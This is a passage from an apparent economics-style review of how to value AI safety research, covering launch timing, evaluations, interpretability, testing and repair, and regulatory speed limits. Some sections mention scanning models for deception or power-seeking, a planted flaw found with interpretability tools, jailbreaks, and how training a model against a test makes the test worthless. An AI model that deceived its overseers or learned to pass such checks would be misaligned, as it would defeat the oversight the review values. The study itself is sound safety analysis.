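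Write p for the chance that a system built today would be aligned and r for the yearly risk of extinction from everything else. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until the launch times p. Waiting raises this product as long as p grows by a larger proportion each year than r, so the best time to launch is when the two are equal. If the danger of the launch, 1 − p, shrinks at a constant yearly rate c, that moment comes when

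1 − p = r / (r + c).

With c at 10% a year and r at 0.1%, humanity should launch once the danger has fallen to about 1%. A government that fears for its own survival may care about a larger r. At 1% a year it would launch at a danger of 9.1%. (The match with the developer's threshold is a coincidence.)

Binder concludes from this gap that publishing a safety technique could increase the risk to humanity. If the technique lowers the danger from 12% to 8%, the frightened government launches at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait. But without the technique, the same government would reach its own threshold in about three years and launch at a 9.1% danger, which is worse. So the technique does harm only if something else, such as a treaty or a more careful rival, would have prevented that later launch.

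Jones's earlier model, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), allows for a more gradual choice, in which society decides how many years to run an AI that brings fast economic growth and some yearly risk of extinction. Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in multiples of a year's consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose from dying and less to gain from another increase in income. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times average consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, the ratio is 5, which is already below six, so society should never turn it on. If the risk is 1%, the ratio is 10. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, the value of a year of life reaches 10 after 40 years of this growth, and society should stop then. By that time,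 the chance of extinction has reached 33%.

If safety research lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9%, the ratio rises to 11.1, society runs the AI for 51 years, and the total chance of extinction rises to 37%. People in the model are better off by their own standards because they have chosen more growth, with less risk for each year of it. But they are also more likely to die from the AI, so the benefit of the research can't come from preventing catastrophe. Similarly, the developer in the running example holds back a system with an 11% chance of danger. A method that removes a fifth of the danger lowers that chance to 8.8%, so the developer deploys, for an expected gain of 3.2 units. The risk to the public rises from zero to 8.8%. Even when research only makes systems safer, whether it lowers total risk depends on how people respond to the extra safety.

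Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which extends Jones's paper of the same title, adds the option of pausing for safety research before deployment, while the economy grows at an ordinary 2% a year. A six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and the AI then brings 30% growth. The pause raises welfare only if extra income keeps much of its value as people get richer and either the future counts heavily or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. Otherwise, the loss from postponing growth outweighs the gain in safety. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4%. These are large effects for a six-month delay, though Houlden cautions against taking them literally.

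Houlden also calculated how long the best pause would be, and in August 2025 reported an error in the table of results. The code had selected pauses that were better than slightly longer or shorter ones, without checking whether a very different length would be better. With the corrected code, some pause is optimal in the cases listed in the correction notice. The original table is still in the post, and the lengths it gives are unreliable.

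### When nobody knows how productive research is

All these models need a rate at which research removes danger. The rate is 10% a year in Binder's example, 5% or 10% over six months in Houlden, and 8.3% a month in Gan. If the best policy depends on that rate, learning it is valuable, even to someone who thinks of research purely as protection.

Gan puts this problem at the centre of the paper. A regulator wants to promise that the combined hazard from three companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each company. It also wants to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The regulator must commit to both before it knows how productive safety research is. Gan works out the least productivity that would make this possible:

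1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so knowledge has to halve it about 5.8 times.
2. A company that puts all its compute into safety research uses 20 times its usual share, but because of diminishing returns it learns only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving then takes 2.9 months at the fitted yield, and all of them take 17.2 months.
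3. The time available is 30 months, made up of the 18 months at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.
4. Since 17.2 / 30 is about 0.57, no rule can keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted figure.

This bound is generous, because a company that spent all its compute on safety would never develop the final model. Gan therefore constructs a policy in which the company spends 12 months on safety research alone and then repeats its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted figure. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy can keep both.

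The price is high, since customers get no service until month 30. A regulator with better evidence could choose something cheaper:

| What the regulator can rule out | Cheapest policy of this kind | Five-year value of services lost | Chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity below 0.69 of the fitted figure | 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute on safety | 13% | 2% |
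| Productivity below the fitted figure | 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute on safety | 4.1% | 8% |

Evidence that research is at least as productive as the fitted figure would save the regulator 8.9% of five years' services. This saving is a value of information because it comes entirely from choosing a different policy. But if productivity is at the fitted figure, the cheaper policy also leaves six more percentage points of catastrophe risk, which offsets some or all of the saving. Anyone who thinks that losing control of AI would be worse than losing about one and a half times the value of five years' services should keep the expensive policy even after the good news, so the news has no value to them in this choice. It is valuable to a regulator that wants to meet a fixed ceiling on risk at the lowest cost.

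The value of the evidence also depends on which rules the regulator is choosing between. Gan compares several, each set to use a year's delay at the fitted productivity. Compute floors hold safety research at 25% of compute and capability research at 7.7%. The pause with safety research begins at month 1.5 and lasts 12 months. The ceiling is the cap on hazard described above, which the company meets by slowing down as much as necessary. In each case the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. The last column is for a regulator who thinks the two levels of productivity are equally likely.

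| Fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points | Research as productive as fitted | Research a quarter as productive | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute floors | 58.6 | 15.3 | 37.0 |
| Pause with safety research | 54.8 | 20.5 | 37.7 |
| Ceiling | 10.5 | −20.1 | −4.8 |

A regulator that can use any of these rules should choose the pause, which gives a fall of 37.7 points. If it could learn the productivity first, it would choose the floors in one case and the pause in the other, for an average fall of 39.6 points. Perfect information therefore adds 1.9 points, about a twentieth of what the pause achieves without it. This is good evidence that protection is what matters.

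If the ceiling is the only rule available, the regulator should reject it, because weak research would force companies to slow down for so long that the smaller monthly hazards would add up to more danger than the slowdown avoided. A regulator that knew how productive research was would impose the ceiling only when research was productive, and could expect risk to fall by 5.3 points. Without that information, it would reject the ceiling and get no reduction in risk.

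Gan's fitted yield may itself include some of the value of information. The stock of safety knowledge covers methods for testing models, seeing inside them and making them safer. In the model, a better test lowers the hazard whether or not anyone withdraws a system that fails it. The yield is probably an average that already allows for how people respond to tests, but that counts against reading it as pure protection. In the regime described by the AI Futures Project, assessors with inside access look for danger, and a company that catches a model misbehaving has reason to withdraw it until it has a remedy. Some of the supposed fall from 75% to 40% would come from people finding things out and changing course, but the two probabilities alone are not enough to tell how much.

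## The case that research is undervalued when counted only as lower risk

Suppose a team finds signs of danger while testing a system, and the company cancels the release. The system is as dangerous as it was before the test, so an analyst who credits research only with making systems safer would value the team's work at zero. But in the running example, the strong test is worth 20.5 units to a developer who acts on it. This gap is the main reason to think safety research is undervalued.

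For a single decision-maker, the value of a research project is the sum of two parts:

value of the project = gain from the lower danger, with no test result to act on + EVSI at the new level of danger.

The earlier project cut the chance of danger from 5% to 4%, which is worth 11 units, and also produced the 60% test, which is worth 14.4. An analyst who counts only the lower risk misses more than half of the project's value, and would rate the project the same as a training method that lowered the danger as much without producing a test.

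Economic models can easily leave out the value of research in informing decisions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a study of whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research, does so by adding testing and interpretability to a single stock of knowledge that scales the hazard down. Even if this approach gets the totals about right, it misleads when used to choose between kinds of safety research. A pure test removes no hazard if nobody responds to its results, so a model that leaves out those responses will rank it below any training method that removes a little.

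### What evaluations and interpretability are supposed to do

The people who argue for evaluations mostly do not expect them to make systems safer directly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by a group from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, addresses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It proposes that developers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and whether it is inclined to use them harmfully. The results should then "inform (or bind)" decisions about training, deployment and security.

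They are specific about what those decisions are. Before a large training run, developers should evaluate smaller models and try to forecast what the bigger one will be like. If the results are bad enough, they should delay the run, pause it, or train a weaker model instead. Before release, they can recommend against deployment or change the plan for it, and after release they should keep reviewing the model and be willing to withdraw it. They should also consider sharing results with regulators and other developers, so that one company's test can improve decisions at several others. (Sharing can also do harm when companies are competing.)

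Some of their advice is about keeping the ability to respond to bad news. They tell developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors that a model will launch on a certain date. The company in the earlier example, which releases its system whatever the test shows, makes this mistake. They also suggest having other useful projects ready to use the chips if a training run stops. This reduces the loss from acting on bad news, which makes the news more valuable. If the freed chips earned 20 units whenever the developer held a system back, the strong test would be worth 23 units instead of 20.5.

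Shevlane and colleagues say that a developer who gets a worrying evaluation result should study why the problem arose and adjust the training to remove it. So part of the benefit they expect from evaluations is a safer system, which an analyst who counts only lower risk might well include. They do not calculate what evaluations are worth or claim that anyone has miscounted.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also starts from the decision. It recommends that designers first identify who will use the results and for what, and only then decide which threats to consider, which capabilities to test for and what score counts as dangerous. In its example, a decision-maker has to allow or refuse the deployment of a system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. This order seems right. The weak test in the running example was worth nothing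 because neither result would have changed the release decision, and its designers could have found that out before building it.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, state the complaint about undervaluation most directly. They say that the value of information about future dangerous capabilities is large and that investment in testing for them is very small. Their model treats a set of tests as a way to estimate how dangerous a system is. Each system has a true danger level, and the estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high. If tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of missing a system that has crossed a danger threshold is

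e^(−k × d),

where k is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far past the threshold the system is. Suppose the tests catch 60% of systems at some distance past the threshold. They will catch 84% of systems twice as far past it and only 37% of those half as far. With the payoffs of the running example and no false alarms, these tests would be worth 30, 42 and 18.4 units.

Bova and colleagues' model shows why tests are worst at catching systems that have only just become dangerous. Because it leaves out the harms, it cannot show that the value of information is large. Their claim that testing is underfunded is plausible, but it rests on the size of the budgets for advancing AI. Large budgets are a reason to think the stakes are high, but for a test to be valuable, it must also be able to change what somebody does.

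### The case for interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan. He hopes researchers will be able to scan a model for a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers would then treat the model and scan it again to see whether the treatment had worked. He expects such scans to be a key part of how companies test and deploy their most capable models.

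So he expects interpretability to help people decide whether to release a model and help them fix it. In one experiment he describes, a team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some made productive use of interpretability tools. He also suggests that researchers who could see inside models might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). That would reduce risk directly, so not everything he hopes for is information in the decision theorist's sense.

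In a footnote, Amodei also doubted that companies would slow down because of risk, given how much money AI can make. He thought a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such "smoking gun" evidence. If he is right, interpretability findings could affect the whole industry, and counting only the systems that researchers repaired would miss most of their value. But the footnote also implies that weaker evidence would change very little. Gan reports that by 2026 Amodei was arguing that slower capability gains could allow an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing.

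People may underestimate the value of information in many fields besides AI. *The Moral Value of Information* argues that people trying to do good often make this mistake, and connects it with how firmly their beliefs are grounded. Two people might both think there is a 5% chance that a system is dangerous, one after years of study and the other as a guess. The article says the guess has low resilience, meaning that new evidence could easily move it, so the same further study is likelier to change the second person's decision. Since few people have long experience with advanced AI systems, there is some reason to expect research about them to be valuable, though it changes a decision only if it moves a belief past the threshold for acting differently.

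### Barrett's way to price research without pricing lives

These arguments give reasons to think information is valuable, but no way to estimate how valuable. Barrett gives a method for calculating this for global catastrophic risks, and by his method a survey that removes no risk by itself can be worth billions of dollars. In his decision tree, a funder who pays for research learns whether the risk is high or low before deciding whether to pay for a measure that reduces it, such as an asteroid deflection system. A funder who skips the research has to decide without knowing.

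Analysts usually compare a measure's cost with the harm it prevents by converting deaths to money using the value of a statistical life, a figure based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Barrett thinks this may be inappropriate for events that could end civilization. He instead scores each measure by how much it lowers the yearly probability of a global catastrophe per dollar spent. He assumes that all global catastrophes are equally bad, so a funder can compare measures without estimating the loss from a catastrophe.

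He then asks how much a funder could pay for research and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as they would have without it. In simplified notation, the answer is

W = C × (R′ / R) − C′,

where C is the cost of the best measure before the research and R is the fall in yearly probability it achieves. C′ and R′ are the same quantities for the best measure after the research, and the value of the research is the average of W over what the research might find.

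Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder can choose between two measures that cost $10 billion each. The first lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 2 in a million. The second lowers it by 5 in a million if a certain theory is true, which has a 30% chance, and otherwise does nothing. The second averages 1.5 in a million, so a funder with no further information picks the first. If research settled whether the theory is true, the funder would pick the second measure 30% of the time and the first 70% of the time, for an average reduction of 2.9 in a million. At the first measure's price of $5 billion per 1-in-a-million reduction, that is worth $14.5 billion. After subtracting the measure's $10 billion cost, the research is worth $4.5 billion.

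Barrett's own illustration has three threats:

- Visible asteroids and comets, of which astronomers have found most of the large ones. The rest cause a global catastrophe about once in 2 million years.
- Dark comets, which reflect little light and which existing surveys may miss until they are on their way to hit the Earth. Their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe could be anything from zero to about 1 in 75,000. (Barrett adds a further uncertainty of about a factor of two to both impact risks.)
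- Nuclear war, with a yearly chance that is most likely 1 in 10,000 and could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

The funder can pay for a programme to track and redirect asteroids, which costs $250 million a year for 30 years, a total of $7.5 billion, and works only on visible objects. The funder could instead store a year's food for 7 billion people, which would help after any of the three disasters. At 70 cents per person per day, this would cost about $1.8 trillion. Each measure removes between 10% and 90% of the risks it addresses, and nobody knows where in that range it falls.

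| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best measure on present information | Food stockpile | Asteroid programme |
| Chance that this measure really is best | 80% | 99.9% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

Including nuclear war changes the best choice and makes the research five times as valuable. Barrett concludes that it is better to study such risks together than one at a time. An analyst who credited research only with lowering risk would have valued this research at zero.

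The dollar figures are only illustrative, and the $400 million is especially fragile. If it comes from the one case in a thousand in which the research changes the choice, the research must be worth about $400 billion on average in those cases. Barrett's simulation had 10,000 runs, so about ten of them would account for the whole figure.

Always picking the measure that scores highest per dollar can also lower overall value for money. With nuclear war left out, a funder who did the research would buy the $1.8 trillion stockpile one time in a thousand. That raises their average spending by about $1.8 billion, or 24%, but raises the average risk removed by less than 9%, so they would remove less risk per dollar overall than a funder who skipped the research and bought the asteroid programme.

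Barrett's figures are for perfect information, so they are upper limits on what a real study could be worth. He mentions AI only as a possible future catastrophe, and suggests in a note that fault trees, diagrams of how events combine to cause a failure, might suit some superintelligence scenarios. Applying the method to AI would require estimating how much each measure lowers the risk, which is as hard as estimating Gan's yield.

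### Testing and repairing

So far in the running example, the developer could not fix a dangerous system after a bad result. Suppose the developer now has a repair that fixes 90% of dangerous systems and does nothing to safe ones, but causes a delay that loses 30 units. The other numbers are as before, including the 5% chance of danger and the strong test (60% and 10%). Nobody can halt the system after release.

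| What the developer does | Expected value | Gain over releasing untested | Dangerous systems released per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release untested | 45 | 0 | 50 |
| Test, and hold back systems that fail | 65.5 | 20.5 | 20 |
| Repair every system | 64.5 | 19.5 | 5 |
| Test, and repair only systems that fail | 70.95 | 25.95 | 23 |

Repairing every system fixes 45 of the 50 dangerous ones in every 1,000. That is worth 49.5 units per system, but the delay loses 30. If the developer tests first, it delays only the 125 systems that fail, which loses an average of 3.75 units per system. The repair fixes 27 of the 30 dangerous systems among those 125, which is worth 29.7 units per system, so the net gain is 25.95.

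A funder who valued the test and the repair separately would add 20.5 and 19.5 to get 40, which overstates their combined value by about 14 units because both deal with many of the same dangerous systems. The test adds only 6.45 if the developer already has the repair, and the repair adds only 5.45 if they already have the test. Someone trying to correct for the undervaluing of tests can therefore overvalue them, by adding the full 20.5 to a total that already includes the repair.

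Without a repair, the test is useful because it stops dangerous releases, but for a developer who would otherwise repair every system, it is useful because most systems no longer have to wait. This saves 26.25 units of delay but lets through 18 more dangerous systems per 1,000, which adds 19.8 units of loss. An analyst who looked only at risk would say that adding the test made things worse, since dangerous releases rise from 5 to 23 per 1,000.

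Whether this is a good trade depends on the stakes. If a dangerous release caused a loss of 2000 units instead of 1000, the developer should repair every system whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing. If the repair were unavailable, the test would be worth 45.5 at these stakes. In general, a developer that can apply a good enough remedy to every system doesn't need to know which ones have the problem.

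At the original stakes, repairing makes sense when the chance of danger is between about 3% and 64%. Below that range, the delay loses more value than the repair saves. Above it, the 10% chance that the repair fails leaves too much risk, and the developer should hold the system back. Even a developer who learned for certain that a system was dangerous should therefore not repair and release it, because that would be worth −40 units. The option to repair also lowers the value of perfect information from 50 units to 30.5.

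Often, though, nobody can fix a system without knowing what is wrong with it. Suppose the test shows what to repair in the systems that fail, and nobody can repair them without it. Then the repair alone is worth nothing, the test alone is worth 20.5, and the two together are worth 25.95. For a company that would never cancel a release but would delay one to fix a fault, the test alone is also worth nothing, but the two together are still worth 25.95. An analyst who counted only lower danger might credit all of that value to the repair, although the repair is useless without the test.

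This second case is closer to what Amodei has in mind with his scans, and to Shevlane and colleagues' advice to study why a problem arose. It is probably the better argument for interpretability, because a test that shows the cause of a problem makes new repairs possible, whereas one that only detects danger competes with general-purpose safety methods. This argument doesn't establish how often current methods can show the cause.

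A test becomes less useful for checking a system if the developer also uses it to train that system. After a repair, a system that failed has a 2.4% chance of still being dangerous. If the developer tests it again, with independent errors, and holds it back if it fails a second time, the second test is worth about 4.6 units for each repaired system. But if the developer trained the system until it passed, it would be certain to pass and the second test would be worth nothing. Amodei therefore wants companies to treat interpretability like a hidden exam. He advises them to be very hesitant to train a model directly on what the scans show, and not to consult the scans too often while adjusting a model's training.

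### How much the omission matters

Good's theorem implies that leaving out the value of information can never overstate how much research is worth to a single decision-maker who reads results correctly and acts on them. But the omitted amount can be anything from zero to the whole value of the project, depending on what else the decision-maker can do, such as repair the system or halt it later.

Counting research only as lower risk sometimes undervalues it by just a small amount. In the paper on the sources of safety compute, Gan considers a regulator who must fix the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works. Among the constant shares Gan tests, committing early loses little, because learning more would not improve the choice much. The loss is larger when safety work also advances capability, which changes the options open to the regulator. But this regulator only divides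 up compute and never decides whether to release a model, so we can't infer much from the result about the value of evaluations. The result also doesn't cover the choice of when to launch, which Bostrom (2026) models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with safety improving over time.

The condition about reading results correctly also matters. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines a signal's value by how much it would help a perfectly rational person, which is the most it could help anyone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that people may misinterpret a signal or give it too much or too little weight. Suppose a developer thinks a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and so would hold it back. They run the strong test, believing that it catches 95% of dangerous systems when it really catches 60%. If the system passes, they think the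 chance of danger has fallen to 1.4% and release it. The real chance is 10%, and running the test leaves them 8 units worse off on average. Shevlane and colleagues warn about this kind of overtrust.

Even a developer who reads the test correctly may increase the risk to other people, for the same reason that a safer training method can. Without a test, the developer would hold back a system that has a 15% chance of being dangerous. With the strong test, the developer releases the system if it passes, which raises the chance of a dangerous release from zero to 6%. People who would bear the harm without sharing in the benefits would be better off if the developer had no test.

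## The case for delaying irreversible steps until more is known

The developer in these examples learns about the danger by running a test or by releasing the system and watching for a warning, but they can also learn by waiting. Within a year, researchers may find better ways to look inside models, or someone may find an unexpected fault in a weaker system. After an irreversible release, these findings would come too late to undo it, so releasing early has a disadvantage that a simple comparison of benefits and harms leaves out.

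In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher considered a planner who must decide whether to develop land without yet knowing how much people will value it wild. Development is permanent, but a planner who leaves the land alone can learn more and still develop it later. Waiting can therefore be right even when development looks better on present information. The argument holds even if the planner is not averse to risk. Claude Henry made the same argument that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

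Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to business in their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. In one example, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of $600, so under the usual rule the firm should build. But a firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises has an expected profit of $773, even though it gives up this year's sale. The OECD advises changing the usual rule in cost-benefit analysis when a decision combines uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more.

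### What waiting is worth to the developer

Suppose the developer cannot undo a release, the chance of danger is 5%, and the payoffs are the same as before. Waiting a year loses 10 units but reveals half of dangerous systems, and it never makes a safe system look dangerous. Out of 1,000 such systems, the developer drops the 25 found to be dangerous and releases the other 975, of which 950 are safe. That is worth 95 − 25 = 70 units per system, or 60 after subtracting the loss from waiting. Releasing at once is worth 45. The developer should therefore wait, even though releasing at once already looks worthwhile and the chance of danger is well below the 9.1% threshold.

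If the developer could halt the system after release, there would be no reason to wait, because releasing at once was worth 70 in the earlier example.

Economists measure the advantage of waiting in two ways, and at least one of them argued that the two were equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the difference:

- Quasi-option value, which comes from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of learning to somebody who is going to wait in any case. A developer who waited a year and learned nothing would then release the system and get 45 − 10 = 35. With learning they get 60, so the quasi-option value is 25.
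- Real option value, which comes from Dixit and Pindyck, is the gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with having to choose now or never. Here it is 60 − 45 = 15.

The quasi-option value and the real option value differ by the 10 units that the delay costs. If the delay cost 30 units, the quasi-option value would still be 25, but waiting would be worth only 40, so the developer should release at once and the real option value would be zero. So waiting is right whenever the real option value is positive, but not always when the quasi-option value is.

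Under Traeger's rule, the developer adds the quasi-option value to the value of still being able to release later without having learned anything, then compares the sum with the value of releasing now. In the original example, the sum is 25 + 35 = 60, which is more than the 45 from releasing now, so the developer should wait. Comparing the quasi-option value of 25 directly with 45 would wrongly favor releasing now.

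The option to wait can also lead to a release that would not otherwise happen. If the chance of danger were 12%, releasing now would lose 32 units on average, so a developer who had to choose now or never would abandon the system. A developer who could wait a year on the same terms would gain 18 units on average. If no sign of danger appeared during that year, the chance of danger would fall to 6.4% and the developer would release the system.

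If a second year of waiting would again reveal half of the remaining dangerous systems, it would save another 12.5 units and cost about 9.8, since delay costs nothing for the few systems the developer has already dropped. A third year would save 6.25 units, which is less than it would cost. So the developer should wait two years, by which time the chance of danger has fallen to 1.3%, and then release.

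### Why time without a disaster raises confidence

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply this reasoning to how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Their examples include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment, and AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production.

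Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one comes, it harms every sector using the new technology in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Only some of these sectors can go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed students' learning.

The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance at the start that a disaster is coming, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Out of 1,000 such economies, a disaster is coming in 200, and in about 126 of those it arrives within the first 20 years. That leaves 874 economies that have gone 20 years without a disaster. One is still coming in 74 of them, or about 8%.

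A sector should switch to the new technology when

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck,

where μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate per year at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the loss covers everything the sector would lose from then on, in present value. As the years pass, the new technology pulls ahead of the old one, so the gain grows, and μ falls. The sectors that would suffer least from a disaster should switch first.

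In the numerical example, the new technology starts out exactly as good as the old one, which improves by 2% a year. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck after a disaster, and the harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. People discount the future at 4% a year. The adoption rule then gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Share of sectors if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | Share of sectors if it improves by 3.8% a year |
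| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | less than 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up because the harm a sector can accept roughly doubles each time the chance of disaster halves. That chance takes about 15 years to fall from 8.4% to 4.2%, and about another 15 to fall to 2%, so the harm a sector can accept grows more in the second period than in the first.

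Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. A disaster would do more harm, because the harm grows with the technology's capability. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. If the technology's growth rate came close to the rate at which people discount the future, almost no sector should adopt it.

The lengths of time are much less reliable than the direction of the result. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser harms, and they say the right values are hugely uncertain. The lengths also depend on how good the new technology is at the start. There is little to gain from hurrying if it is no better than the old one, but if it began 50% better and then improved by 2.6% a year, the same rule would have about 12% of sectors switch on the first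 day.

The model also assumes that the disaster would become apparent at the same rate whether every sector had adopted the technology or none had. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher made the same kind of assumption, and called it "independent learning". Acemoglu and Lensman defend it on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use, though they accept that early adoption might speed up the learning. Years without a disaster are much weaker evidence of safety if the danger comes only from systems far more capable than those in use, because a disaster would not have happened yet even if one were coming.

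In this model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the uses that harm society most may do little harm to the firm. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the harms. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler rule that bars the sectors with the greatest potential for harm from using the technology until a fixed date and leaves the rest free. If sectors differ only in how much harm they would suffer and firms bear less than the full harm, some rule of this kind always improves on no regulation.

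### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator who sets a fixed date must guess in advance how quickly the evidence will arrive. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that doesn't require this guess. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology over time and cannot scale it back down. The firm learns both by waiting at a given scale and by increasing the scale. These two kinds of learning can interact, since a side effect may appear only at a large scale and after enough time.

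The technology is either good or bad for society. The firm knows at least as much about which it is as the regulator does, but their interests differ because the firm bears less of the harm or gets more of the gain than society does. The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how far their interests differ, so it wants the rule with the best worst-case result.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator should use an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the firm's pace at the rate it would scale up the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. The firm may go more slowly without penalty, but not faster. The cap rises more quickly after good news and can stay where it is after bad news.

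Their first theorem is that no other rule, including any system of taxes, offers a better guarantee. Part of the proof is that the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case the regulator could do no better than to control the technology itself. So no rule can guarantee more than direct control would achieve.

The cap always does at least this well. If the firm goes up to the cap, the result is the one the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops short, it has learned something bad or wants to keep the scale low in case bad news arrives. Because the firm favors the technology more than society does, any reason good enough to stop the firm is good enough for society too. For example, the earlier developer who bore only part of the harm would hold a system back only if the chance of danger exceeded 25%, while society's threshold is 9.1%.

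The second theorem shows that, if the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to replace it later, whatever happens. Any rule with the best guarantee must set the same cap and must not, on balance, charge the firm for scaling up to it. Such a rule could still pay the firm to scale up, but once the firm was partway there, the regulator would want to level out the payments so that a firm with bad news would be more willing to stop. A regulator who expects to change a rule in this way cannot credibly commit to it. Koh and Sanguanmoo work backwards from the final period to show that only the plain cap avoids this problem.

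They keep this argument separate from the one that waiting buys time to make the technology safer, which AI companies often use and which Gan's model is about. To include it, they let a bad technology turn into a good one at some rate as time passes, and this rate can be lower at larger scales, where harms may be harder to fix. A speed limit that takes account of this is still the best rule. In the running example, suppose that safety work during the year's wait also reduces the chance of danger from 5% to 4%:

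| What the year brings | Value of waiting | Gain over releasing now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35 | −10 |
| A safer system | 46 | 1 |
| News about the danger | 60 | 15 |
| Both | 66 | 21 |

The safety work alone would barely justify the delay. Most of the value of waiting comes from what the developer learns, but this depends on the invented assumption that the developer could identify half of dangerous systems by waiting a year.

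In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They leave open how fast AI development should go, where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

### When expecting to learn is a reason to act sooner

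For an all-or-nothing step that nobody can undo, the more people expect to learn, the more cautious they should be today. Epstein (1980) gives a short proof in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Taking the step now is worth the same however much people expect to learn, because nobody can act on the information afterwards. Waiting is worth at least as much with better information as with worse. So anyone who would wait when they expected to learn a little would also wait when they expected to learn a lot.

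The answer is less clear when people choose how much to do. One of Epstein's examples is a planner who can pave over any amount of farmland and should pave less if better information is coming. Another is a person deciding how much of their wealth to spend now, who may spend more if better information is coming, even though they can't get the money back. Better information will help them use their savings well, which is a reason to save more, but it also means that they can manage with less. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some conclusions about option value need changing when a planner can choose any level of development.

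Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a product that may turn out to be toxic, where the harm depends on the total amount that people have consumed. They ask whether people should consume less today if scientists are going to find out more about the harm. The prospect of learning has two opposite effects:

- People will be able to adjust once they know more, so they can put off the sacrifice. Gollier and colleagues call this the "learn then act" strategy.
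- People who expect to adjust will consume a lot if the news is good, so they will end up exposed to more risk. Careful people prepare for a riskier future by cutting back now.

The second effect is stronger only if people's prudence, which is how strongly they save in response to future risk, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For a standard family of preferences, this means that the prospect of learning is a reason for caution if each doubling of income adds more to a person's well-being than the last, and a reason to consume more now if each doubling adds less. If each adds the same, as in the earlier example from Jones, the prospect of learning makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues call the conditions that favour caution "quite restrictive but plausible". They also find basically the same result with or without an irreversibility constraint.

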